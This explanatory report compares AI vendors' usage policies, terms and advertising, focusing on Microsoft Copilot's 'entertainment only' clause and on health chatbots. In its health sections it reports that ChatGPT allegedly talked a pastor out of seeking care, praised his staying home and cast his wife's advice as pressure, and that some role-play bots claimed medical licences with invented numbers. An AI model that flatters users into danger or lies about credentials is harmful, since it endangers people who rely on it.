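# Gaps between AI usage policies and the uses vendors advertise

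## What usage policies, terms, model specifications and advertising each say

The same AI chatbot can draft a letter, explain a blood test, write software or keep a lonely person company, so the company that sells it has to tell people what it is for. The company's advertising shows people using the product, its usage policy lists what customers may not do, and its terms of service set out what it promises (usually very little) and who is liable when something goes wrong. Different people write these texts for different readers, and the texts do not always agree. A company can advertise a use that its own policy forbids, or one where its terms warn customers not to rely on the result.

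Usually nobody notices that a product's advertisement and its contract disagree. The disagreement starts to matter when someone loses money or gets hurt, because the customer then relies on the advertisement and the company on the contract.

Companies have reasons for restrictive rules. They cannot foresee everything that millions of people will try, monthly subscriptions cannot pay for unlimited legal claims, and many countries reserve some medical and legal advice to licensed professionals. Anthropic says its *Usage Policy* for the Claude models aims to balance enabling beneficial uses with mitigating potential harms. Klyman (2024) argues in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers restrict uses largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risk. The same rule can both prevent harm and protect the developer.

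### Who is involved

The vendor is the company that develops an AI product and sells or offers it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is a business or professional that builds the vendor's model into a service or uses it to handle other people's affairs, such as a clinic with a chatbot on its website or a solicitor who drafts documents with the model. The user operates the product, often for their own affairs. An affected third party is someone who has no dealings with the vendor, such as a person whose face appears in an image that a stranger generated.

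These roles depend more on the situation than on the person. A nurse is a user when she asks a chatbot about her own rash and a deployer when she asks about a patient. A company can also hold more than one role. Microsoft is the vendor of Copilot, its AI assistant. But Microsoft (2026) discloses in its Transparency Note for Copilot that the product runs partly on models from OpenAI and other developers, so it is also a deployer in relation to those developers.

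### The documents

The vendor's account of what a product is for appears in six kinds of document. The vendor writes nearly all of them, though the department responsible varies by company.

| Document | Usual author | Whom it binds | Likely readers | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Policy and safety staff, with lawyers | Users and deployers | Compliance staff at business customers; few individuals | A warning, limits on the account, or loss of it |
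| Terms of service | Lawyers | Vendor and customer | Lawyers, mostly once a dispute has begun | A contract claim, within the limits the terms set |
| Model specification | Research and policy staff | Nobody by contract; the vendor trains the model towards it | Researchers, journalists, software developers | Perhaps retraining; normally no contract claim for the user |
| Safety note or system card | Safety staff | Nobody by contract | Researchers, regulators, careful buyers | Nothing direct, though a false statement may be unlawful |
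| Advertising and demonstrations | Marketing staff and agencies | The vendor, through consumer and advertising law | The public | A complaint from a regulator, a competitor or a buyer |
| Customer stories and usage statistics | Marketing or research staff, sometimes with the customer | The vendor, where it uses them to sell | Prospective buyers, journalists | The same as for advertising |

A vendor makes its usage policy (many companies call it an acceptable-use policy) contractually binding by referring to it in the terms of service or, for a model that people can download, by writing it into a copyright licence. Klyman notes that such a licence may not be enforceable, since it is unclear whether copyright covers machine-learning models. Vendors usually act against a user's account rather than sue. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Under OpenAI's *Usage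 policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, a user who breaks the rules may lose access and can appeal.

Anthropic applies its usage policy to anyone who submits an input, including the end users of other companies' products that run on Claude. Someone using a travel agent's chatbot may never have heard of Anthropic or agreed to its policy, and it is doubtful that contract law would bind that person to it. The travel agent, however, has an account that it could lose.

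A single vendor can have several sets of terms. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists separate terms for advertising tools, merchant feeds, financial services and a ChatGPT Wallet, among others. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail wherever they conflict with the customer's main agreement. At Anthropic, the contract depends on how the customer buys. Someone who uses the programming tool Claude Code through a Pro plan comes under the terms for individuals, while someone who uses it through the API (the interface for software developers) comes under the commercial terms.

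A model specification covers the model's behaviour, while a usage policy covers the user's. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are examples of model specifications. Klyman, who calls them "model behavior policy", treats such rules as one way to build a usage policy into a model, by training it to refuse what the policy forbids. This was a fair description of some early models. Meta reported that in training Llama 2 it had tried to reduce, among other risks, "unqualified advice" on medicine, finance and law, and the Llama 2 licence had matching rules. But a vendor can also choose to train its model to answer questions that its usage policy still restricts.

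Vendors report a product's known limits and test results in safety notes and system cards. Klyman points out that model cards, the older form of these documents, are not enforceable contracts, so calling a use out of scope in one is not equivalent to prohibiting it. Microsoft also uses its Copilot note to list intended uses, from shopping to having the assistant draft and send email, and to encourage users to review all content before acting on it.

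Advertising reaches the most people and carries the fewest conditions. It includes staged demonstrations and, arguably, product names. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude for Small Business as a package for work like payroll planning, month-end close and invoice chasing, which makes its intended uses clear without a policy document. Customer stories also show what a product is for, and a vendor that publishes one has chosen a real firm's use as an example for others to follow.

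Usage statistics are a different kind of evidence because they show what a vendor knows about how people use its product. Anthropic has published six editions of its Economic Index, each using millions of anonymised conversations to track which tasks people bring to Claude. A vendor that counts how often people ask a certain kind of question will struggle to argue later that it could not have expected such questions.

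### The contract terms that move risk

Four clauses in a vendor's terms of service matter most. In a warranty disclaimer, the vendor declines to promise a certain quality or result, such as accurate answers. A liability cap limits what the customer can recover. If the cap equals a year's fees, a customer who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240, however large the loss. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often stops customers from bringing claims as a group. An indemnity is one party's promise to pay claims and costs that fall on the other.

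Indemnities can protect either the vendor or the customer. In the Llama licences that Klyman examined, Meta requires the user to cover any third-party claim "arising out of or related to your use or distribution" of the model. OpenAI promises its API customers that it will cover claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer or its end users knew or should have known. Businesses would probably hesitate to buy without such a promise, but it does not cover other kinds of harm, such as a clinic's chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose.

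The disclaimer, liability cap and arbitration clause generally do not bind third parties, who have not agreed to the terms. A person whose likeness appears in a generated image, for example, can take the vendor to court. The indemnity may then let the vendor pass the cost on to the user.

### How many rules, and how much enforcement

Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and identified 127 distinct restrictions in them. Anthropic had 69 of the restrictions, OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. All 30 developers banned illegal content and 26 banned misinformation or disinformation. Only 8 restricted medical advice, and 5 of those (Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also restricted legal and financial advice.

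Klyman gave two rules the same code only when their wording was nearly identical, so a high count partly reflects detailed drafting. A single ban on everything unlawful may prohibit as much as twenty specific bans.

This variety causes trouble for deployers. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon, and Anthropic's list agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. A cloud company offering these models would have to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that any had built the tools to do so. Developers did not disclose much more about their own enforcement. Of the 14 that filed transparency reports in 2024, 10 gave some high-level detail about enforcement and 8 disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

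*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an update, but it measures what companies disclose and doesn't count their rules again. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 41, though the researchers had also made the test stricter and changed the set of companies. Microsoft declined to take part.

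The companies did better on usage policies, averaging 69%, and only Anthropic scored 100%. Two of the five indicators raised the average because they require a company only to disclose who may use its model and for what, and all 13 companies passed both. The other three cover how the company enforces its policy, how often, and whether the rules vary by region, and on these the companies together earned 19 of 39 possible points. In 2024 OpenAI had described human reviewers, automated classifiers and penalties that rose from a warning to a ban, but in the system card for o3, its flagship model in the 2025 round, Wan and colleagues found a much sparser account. The passage they quote concerns only the refusal of some image requests.

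A vendor's rules are public, but hardly anyone outside the company can see how it applies them. This makes it harder to compare the rules with the vendor's advertising, because the text of a rule doesn't show whether the vendor enforces it every day or has never enforced it.

### Four kinds of gap

Contradictions between these documents come in four kinds, which are worth separating because they leave the user in different positions. The examples are invented.

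1. The vendor advertises a use and forbids it. A commercial shows a landlord letting the chatbot pick a tenant, and the usage policy bans automated housing decisions.
2. The vendor advertises a use and disclaims it. The slogan is "Taxes done right", and the terms warn customers not to rely on the product for tax.
3. The vendor trains the model to serve a use and restricts that use in its policy. The model drafts a full will for anyone who asks, and the policy requires a lawyer to review every will.
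4. The vendor places a duty on someone who cannot carry it out. The terms of a translation app make the traveller responsible for checking the Polish, and she bought the app because she does not read Polish.

A customer who uses a product in an advertised way that the usage policy forbids has broken the contract. If the terms only disclaim the use, the customer hasn't broken the contract but has no promise from the vendor to rely on if, for example, the tax return is wrong. If the model is trained to answer requests that the policy forbids, the customer may never learn that the rule exists.

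Usage policies can impose a duty that users cannot meet even when no advertising is involved. Klyman gives the example of rules against generating self-harm content. Holding users responsible may be workable when they set out to spread such material, but not when they are vulnerable and turn to the model for help.

Many apparent conflicts between documents are not gaps. OpenAI forbids fraud and weapons development, but no advertisement promotes either, so the rule does not conflict with the advertising. A rule and an advertisement can also concern different people. Licensed advice is advice on one person's situation that the law reserves to professionals such as doctors and lawyers. OpenAI aims its rule on such advice at those who build or offer tools for others, so a commercial in which a woman asks about her own knee does not contradict it. A warning that the product makes mistakes contradicts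 the advertising only if the vendor has advertised the product as reliable for the same task.

An old commercial that conflicts with a new rule may show only that the company changed its policy. The changelog of OpenAI's policy has fourteen entries since February 2021. Side agreements are harder to deal with. OpenAI grants chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. A customer story that seems to show a forbidden use may therefore show a permitted one, and readers usually cannot tell which. A small firm that copies the use without such an agreement still breaches the policy.

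## Microsoft Copilot: sold for work, described as entertainment

Microsoft sells Copilot in two main versions. The consumer version is a chatbot that anyone can use for free, within limits. The business version, which Microsoft launched in November 2023 as Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside Word, Excel and Outlook and can draw on a company's own files. Each version has its own contract, and Microsoft describes Copilot as entertainment only in the consumer one. When that clause spread online in April 2026, many readers missed that it didn't apply to the business version.

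### The consumer terms

The Copilot Terms of Use (Microsoft, 2025), which took effect on 24 October, cover the consumer version. Most of the text is in plain, friendly English, starting with a welcome to "your personal AI companion". Further down, in a list of warnings, Microsoft states that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for "important advice". Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind and does not promise that Copilot will work as intended.

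Other parts of the same document fit poorly with the description of Copilot as entertainment. Microsoft asks users to check what Copilot tells them "before you make decisions or act", which assumes that people do use its answers this way. The October revision also added terms for shopping through Copilot and for Actions, which are tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf and for which the user is "solely responsible".

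The user also has to indemnify Microsoft against any claims, losses and expenses "arising from or relating to your use of Copilot", including lawyers' fees. That clause has no upper limit, but the Microsoft Services Agreement, the wider contract for Microsoft's consumer products, limits what a user can recover from Microsoft to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes this limit from the version in force since 30 September 2026.

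Suppose that someone using the free version has Copilot write a review accusing a builder of fraud, and posts it. If the builder sues Microsoft, she may have to pay the company's legal costs. If Copilot misreads her lease and she loses a $2,000 deposit, she can recover $10. (Both results assume that a court would enforce the clauses.)

### The advertising

On 13 November 2026, Microsoft advertised "One Copilot for every part of your day" on copilot.com, listing work, life and school. It invited visitors to find "trusted information" and get "grounded answers that help you make informed decisions". The 2025 terms list copilot.com among the places where they apply.

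The entertainment clause was certainly in force on 17 March 2026, though Microsoft may have reworded its terms by November. On that March date, Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026) described AI products that were moving from answering questions to "executing multi-step tasks" and would leave customers more time for "higher-value work". It also announced that Microsoft would bring consumer and commercial Copilot together as "one unified effort". But the message was about a reorganisation and also covered business products, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft was selling the free chatbot as an office tool.

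The product's features are better evidence. Until August 2026 the consumer version included Deep Research, and Microsoft says on a support page that people used it to create "detailed reports and analyses". Microsoft also counts drafting and sending email among Copilot's intended uses, and few people would call either of these entertainment.

Microsoft's terms mostly disclaim the work use that the company advertises, but one sentence may forbid it: "You can only use Copilot for your own personal use." If "personal" excludes paid work, someone who writes a report for an employer from a personal account is breaching the contract by doing what Microsoft suggests on its home page. But the sentence comes straight after a ban on bots, so Microsoft may mean only that people should not automate their access or use Copilot for others.

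The Services Agreement also forbids people to use Microsoft's AI services, without appropriate human oversight, for decisions that could seriously affect someone's finances, legal position or job prospects. An advertisement about informed decisions probably doesn't contradict this rule, because someone who checks Copilot's answer and then decides for herself has supplied the oversight. The advertisement is still incompatible with the phrase "entertainment purposes only".

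### Microsoft's reply

In April 2026, Microsoft called the phrase "for entertainment purposes" "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing. It said the wording was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today" and that it would change it "with our next update". Business Insider reported the statement, and Briefly reposted it in *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*.

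Microsoft's archive of old terms supports the first part. The *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which date from when people joined a waitlist to try the chatbot, already include the phrase "for entertainment purposes" and require users to indemnify the company. By 2025, Microsoft had added the word "only" and changed the warning against using the service for "advice of any kind" to one about "important advice". In October 2025, it also announced that it had rewritten and reorganised its terms to make them "clearer and simpler". The Bing explanation accounts for the phrase's origin, but is less convincing about why the phrase remained after a rewrite that added shopping.

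Microsoft's promise was also limited to changing the "entertainment purposes" phrasing. It did not cover the warranty disclaimer or the indemnity, so Microsoft could delete the word "entertainment" without changing users' legal position.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has made even that change. It revised the Services Agreement, effective 30 September 2026, and its summary of the revision, *Updates*, lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clarification of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. But the entertainment clause is in the separate Copilot terms, so the revision does not show whether that clause has changed.

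### What a business customer gets instead

The 2025 consumer terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot apps or services unless a specific app or service says they do. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* noted this and said Microsoft alone was to blame for the confusion. A company that buys Copilot for its staff is covered by Microsoft's Product Terms, the contract for business customers.

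Which contract applies to Copilot can depend on the user's account. Under Microsoft's older *Copilot in Windows (Preview) Supplemental Terms*, the Copilot that came with Windows could be covered by any of three sets of terms: the consumer terms, those for a version with extra data protection for organisations, or the Product Terms. Two colleagues could type the same question into the same box, with only one of them covered by the consumer terms, which describe Copilot as entertainment.

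Business customers get some advantages. Their own security, privacy and compliance controls still apply when staff use Copilot through a work account, and data from that account does not flow into personal accounts.

Business customers have their own restrictions, which change often. SAMexpert, a firm that follows Microsoft's licensing, reports in *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that the June 2026 edition of the Product Terms rewrote the rules on AI services for the third month in a row, and that Microsoft did not announce several of the changes. In mid-June Microsoft updated its acceptable-use policy "for clarity", but SAMexpert (2026) found three new prohibitions in it, which apply to every online service. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another clarification on 15 November, this time of the terms on responsible use of AI output.

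### One name for many products

*Are You Not Entertained?*, Thurrott's commentary on the April episode, counts more than 100 products and services that carry the Copilot name. Directions on Microsoft (2025) notes that many of them use different core technology and draw on different data. A warning about one Copilot may therefore not apply to another, and a reader who sees only the name can't tell whether it does.

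Journalists had the same difficulty. Business Insider contrasted the entertainment clause with the praise that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot when speaking to investors in January, but the clause does not cover that product.

It is less clear which terms apply to home subscribers. Microsoft 365 Personal and Family have their own licence, but the 2025 Copilot terms also cover conversations with Copilot "through other Microsoft apps" and override the other agreements where they conflict. A Personal subscriber who asks Copilot to tidy up a job application in Word could reasonably wonder which contract applies.

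Since August 2026, the names have been even less help in telling the consumer and business products apart. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, reported that Microsoft had started to combine the two, with a colour-coded cue to show people whether they are in their work or personal account. The business service had over 30 million paid seats by then. Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* (2026) reported that the merged app appears as "Copilot", and Microsoft's support pages now call the business licence "Microsoft Copilot". The 2025 terms distinguish the two products by the name "Microsoft 365 Copilot", which Microsoft is phasing out. They also list copilot.com as a consumer address, though people now sign in there for work as well. The merger may simplify daily use, but it also makes the entertainment clause, if it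 survives, much easier to apply to the wrong product.

### The review of Microsoft's productivity claims

The National Advertising Division, part of a system that the American advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, examined on its own initiative the advertising claims on Microsoft's website. It closed the case on 30 May 2025. Its decision, *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), concerns only the business version of Copilot.

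| Claim | Microsoft's evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can summarise large amounts of data and draft new content | Product demonstrations | Supported |
| Copilot works with a user's files without material limits (implied) | Data showing that few users reached the limits | No change recommended |
| Copilot works "seamlessly across all your data" | Product demonstrations and some customer feedback | Microsoft should disclose the limits of Business Chat |
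| The share of users who "say they are more productive" rises from 67% at 6 weeks to 75% after more than 10 | A survey of 885 business users | Microsoft should drop the claim or disclose its basis |
| Five figures on time saved and financial return, such as everyday tasks "29% faster" | Not reviewed | Microsoft withdrew them during the inquiry |

The Division based its finding on "seamlessly" partly on the brand name. Business Chat, the chatbot in the business package, could produce only text, so a user who wanted a Word document or a set of slides had to copy the text across by hand. Copilot in Word could create the document directly. Since Microsoft called both Copilot, the Division concluded that customers would not necessarily understand the difference.

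The survey had asked people how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they felt more productive. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. The Division answered that exact percentages and numbers of weeks make a claim sound like a measurement, even with the word "say" in it. It also thought that people who know Copilot as a productivity tool might be inclined to report that it had made them productive. This was a fairly strict reading of a sentence that did report what users had said. The finding leaves open whether Copilot saves time, since the Division found only that a survey of opinions could not prove it.

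The withdrawn figures were the boldest, including a projected return of 112% to 457% over three years. Microsoft told the Division that it had removed them in the ordinary course of business, so the Division did not rule on whether they were true. Microsoft welcomed the findings in its favour and disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing, in a statement partly quoted in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). It agreed to follow the recommendations.

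Microsoft had also argued that its customers were well informed. It sold Copilot as an add-on to an existing subscription, and buyers could question an account manager during a purchase that typically took about nine months. The Division replied that nothing a customer learns during the sale can correct a misleading public advertisement. Microsoft's argument would also be weaker today. Hale (2026) reported on 3 December in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365 subscription* that businesses can buy Copilot on its own, so some buyers may never have dealt with Microsoft before.

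The Division similarly requires small-print disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, and they cannot contradict the advertisement's main message. It did not review the consumer terms, but by that standard, "for entertainment purposes only" would do little to qualify an advertisement that promises help with informed decisions.

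## Health: chatbots promoted for medical questions

Microsoft's terms describe the consumer version of Copilot as entertainment, but customers also ask it about their symptoms. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), Microsoft reported more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across its consumer AI products, including Bing searches. OpenAI's figures cover only ChatGPT. In January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people ask the chatbot about health or wellness each week, and more than 40 million do so each day. About seven in ten of the health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

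OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk have also invited people to ask their chatbots medical questions, but the small print includes disclaimers about diagnosis and treatment.

### The products and what they are not for

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman brought on stage Carolina Millon, a patient who had learned within a week that she had three cancers. She said she had pasted a biopsy report into ChatGPT to understand it before she could speak to a doctor, and later used ChatGPT to think through radiation treatment, which her doctors disagreed about. Her husband, also on stage, worked at OpenAI. The written announcement called GPT-5 the company's best model yet for health questions and added that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional".

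These two messages are compatible in Millon's case because she used the chatbot alongside care from several doctors. But her story was persuasive because ChatGPT helped when a doctor was unavailable or undecided. Someone who asks at two in the morning, or who has no doctor, may use it the same way and end up replacing medical care with it.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. The company suggests using it to understand test results and prepare for appointments. It also says that ChatGPT Health should "support, not replace" medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, wording that matters under medical-device law. In ordinary conversation, however, explaining a test result is hard to distinguish from diagnosing. If a woman uploads her records and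 asks why her liver enzymes are high, a useful answer will probably name conditions she might have.

ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI introduced the same week, is for hospitals and their staff. Its first customers included Cedars-Sinai and HCA Healthcare. The gap between the promotion and the terms of use is much narrower for this product, because a clinician reads the answer first and has the training to reject it if it is wrong.

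Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare a few days later. Most of it concerns administration, such as billing codes and insurers' coverage rules, but individual subscribers in the United States can also connect their health records and ask Claude to summarise their history or explain a result. Anthropic said that Claude would include disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to professionals. Outsiders can test that promise, unlike a statement that a product is "not intended" for something, because it describes how the model will behave.

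Musk made the most direct invitation. In October 2024 he asked people on X to submit X-rays, PET scans and MRIs to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, and called its analysis "already quite accurate". He has repeated the invitation since. Meanwhile, on its help page for Grok, X told users to verify the chatbot's answers independently and not to share sensitive or confidential information with it. Users who upload their own MRIs go against that advice, since medical scans are sensitive information.

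### Warnings inside the answers

Few people read a help page before asking a chatbot about a rash, so they are most likely to see a warning if it is in the answer. In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers contained one. They put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They also gave 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions to the models that could read images.

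The share of answers to the written questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to below 1% in 2025. For answers about images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. Models that read the images more accurately also tended to include disclaimers less often.

The researchers counted only answers that acknowledged in some way that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count, so the models may have kept telling people to see a doctor while dropping the sentence about their own limits. The researchers also looked only at the answers, which excludes ChatGPT's permanent notice near the chat box that it can make mistakes.

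Vendors dropped the warning from chatbot answers but kept it in their terms and announcements. Users now see it mostly in documents they are unlikely to open, and vendors can still point to it after something goes wrong. There is a reasonable case for removing it from answers, because people stop reading a warning that appears under every one, and the warning matters less when a model is right more often.

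### How well the chatbots do

A model can contain extensive medical knowledge and still be of little help to a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use, which for most was a search engine.

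Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People who talked to the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well on both.

*AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, attributes the difference largely to users who left out symptoms and chatbots that failed to ask about them. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor taking a history doesn't expect them to. A reminder to consult a professional would not have fixed the problem, since the participants were trying to work out whether they needed to see one.

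All three models date from 2024 and are far less capable than those on sale in December 2026. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but the trial did not test them.

The results look better when clinicians supply the information. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, a preprint first posted in 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave real emergency-department records to a model from OpenAI's o1 series. Using the information available at triage, the model reached the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while each of two experienced physicians did so in about half. Staff had already examined the patients and written the notes, so the model did not have to get the details from patients at home.

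Korom and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, studied a GPT-4o assistant that checked clinicians' decisions at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Their paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covers 39,849 visits. They report that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

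These are good reasons to sell AI to clinics, but weaker reasons to sell a product that people use alone, and such a product did badly in the main test. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

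ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see someone within a day or two. In borderline cases, reassurance from a friend or relative multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, which ArentFox Schiff put at about a fourfold rise in probability. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

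The researchers tested the early 2026 version of the product, and OpenAI can change the underlying model at any time. They also wrote the cases out in full. A real user might add a symptom only after a follow-up question, or forget to mention one, as happened in the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues.

The researchers separately checked whether a crisis message appeared when a case described suicidal thoughts. It failed to appear in 10 of 14 scenarios, and it appeared less reliably when the patient had described a method. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on behalf of a Florida pastor, combines this finding with the emergency result and concludes that ChatGPT Health becomes less reliable as a crisis becomes more acute. But the crisis-message finding concerns suicide risk, not medical emergencies such as blood clots or failing lungs, and the emergency result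 is serious on its own.

When OpenAI later announced GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, it claimed a 71% reduction in factual problems in health answers, after more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 responses. That is a large improvement in the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how many people go to hospital in time, which the triage test tried to approximate.

### Characters that claim a licence

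OpenAI tells people that ChatGPT isn't a doctor, but chatbots on some other services have claimed to be one. Character.AI hosts fictional characters that its users create, and BBC News reported that one of them, called Psychologist, had received 78 million messages by January 2024. In April 2025 the technology site 404 Media found user-made therapist chatbots on Meta's AI Studio that claimed to hold licences and made up licence numbers when asked.

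Character.AI displays a notice that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. It adds a warning to characters whose names include words such as "doctor" or "therapist". But if a user doubts the warning and asks the character whether it is qualified, the character may say that it is.

In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI, alleging that the company's chatbots had breached the state's Medical Practice Act by posing as licensed medical professionals, in one case with an invented licence number. ArentFox Schiff note that commentators have described this as the first state enforcement action of its kind.

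Character.AI says that users write the characters for entertainment and role-play, and that its disclaimers make this clear. The company did not advertise a psychiatrist. A user created the character, and the model generated the details. But Character.AI runs the model and could train it never to claim a real licence. That would be much easier than checking millions of characters by hand, and would affect hardly any fiction.

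### The Florida pastor's suit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in July 2026. He says that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care for weeks before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. His case depends on how much ChatGPT behaved like a doctor and how few warnings it gave, as the messages his lawyers quote contain no claim to a medical licence. The details below about his conversations and illness are allegations, although OpenAI can presumably check the quoted messages against its own records.

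Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that several doctors had dismissed his symptoms. At first he asked mostly about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test result, and ChatGPT interpreted it, asked whether it was his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. By March it was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements.

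On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. At home, ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". Two days later he was on the floor and unable to walk. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the distance to his recliner, and it told him how to get back into the chair.

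Members of Winters's church told him he was crazy not to go to hospital. When he told ChatGPT this, it called his decision to stay at home "incredibly brave". On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His doctors concluded that lack of movement had caused the clots. They also thought a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

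The day after the embolism, according to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT encouraged Winters to recover at home instead of attending the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. His wife is a registered nurse, and when he replied that she would make him go, ChatGPT described her advice as pressure.

#### Reliance and fading disclaimers

Winters's lawyers partly blame ChatGPT's design for his reliance on it. Its memory feature, which OpenAI had switched on by default, stored details of his faith and illnesses, and its answers to medical questions began to sound like sermons. It called a set of stretches he had completed "a form of worship". The lawyers argue that this made him trust ChatGPT more than the people around him and kept him talking, which benefited OpenAI.

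They include a graph in which disclaimers become rarer as his use grows. The graph covers only one man's conversations, as counted by his own lawyers, so it is not strong evidence about other users. But it suggests a problem that Sharma and colleagues could not have detected by comparing answers to separate questions. A model might include a warning in its first answer but omit it from its two-hundredth, when the user has come to depend on the model. In connection with an earlier lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

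The only standing warning the lawyers mention is that ChatGPT can make mistakes and users should check important information. Winters checked with ChatGPT itself, repeatedly asking whether it was certain that he didn't need a doctor.

#### What he alleges about advertising

The lawyers' public statements about advertising go further than their complaint. In Tech Justice Law's press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, one of them accuses OpenAI of actively promoting itself "as a reliable source of medical guidance". The complaint alleges that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as a safe, helpful tool for general assistance with built-in safeguards. It also quotes a 2024 statement that models of this type "can widen access to health-related information". That is rather mild for medical advertising, and OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4o's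 system card that the health effects needed more research.

The more striking promotion came too late to have influenced Winters. OpenAI put Millon on stage about four weeks after Winters's embolism and launched ChatGPT Health the following January. The lawyers cite ChatGPT Health mainly to argue that other people are now in danger. They write that Winters, like many consumers, came to ChatGPT because it gave him immediate answers on almost any subject, and they do not identify an advertisement that he saw and relied on.

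This may matter less to his claims about design and missing warnings, which depend largely on whether OpenAI could foresee that people would use ChatGPT as he did. The usage figures support his argument that it could, but the complaint cites them carelessly. Its introduction puts the number of people consulting ChatGPT about health at hundreds of millions every day, while a later passage gives OpenAI's actual figure of over 230 million a week.

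#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has publicly replied that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. It added that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* repeats these statements from Futurism alongside the company's invitation to upload health records to ChatGPT Health.

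The second point has some merit. Emergency staff saw Winters five weeks before the embolism and did not send him to hospital, and his family and congregation urged him to go. A court may decide that Winters is partly responsible, or that no one could have been sure in June what was wrong with him.

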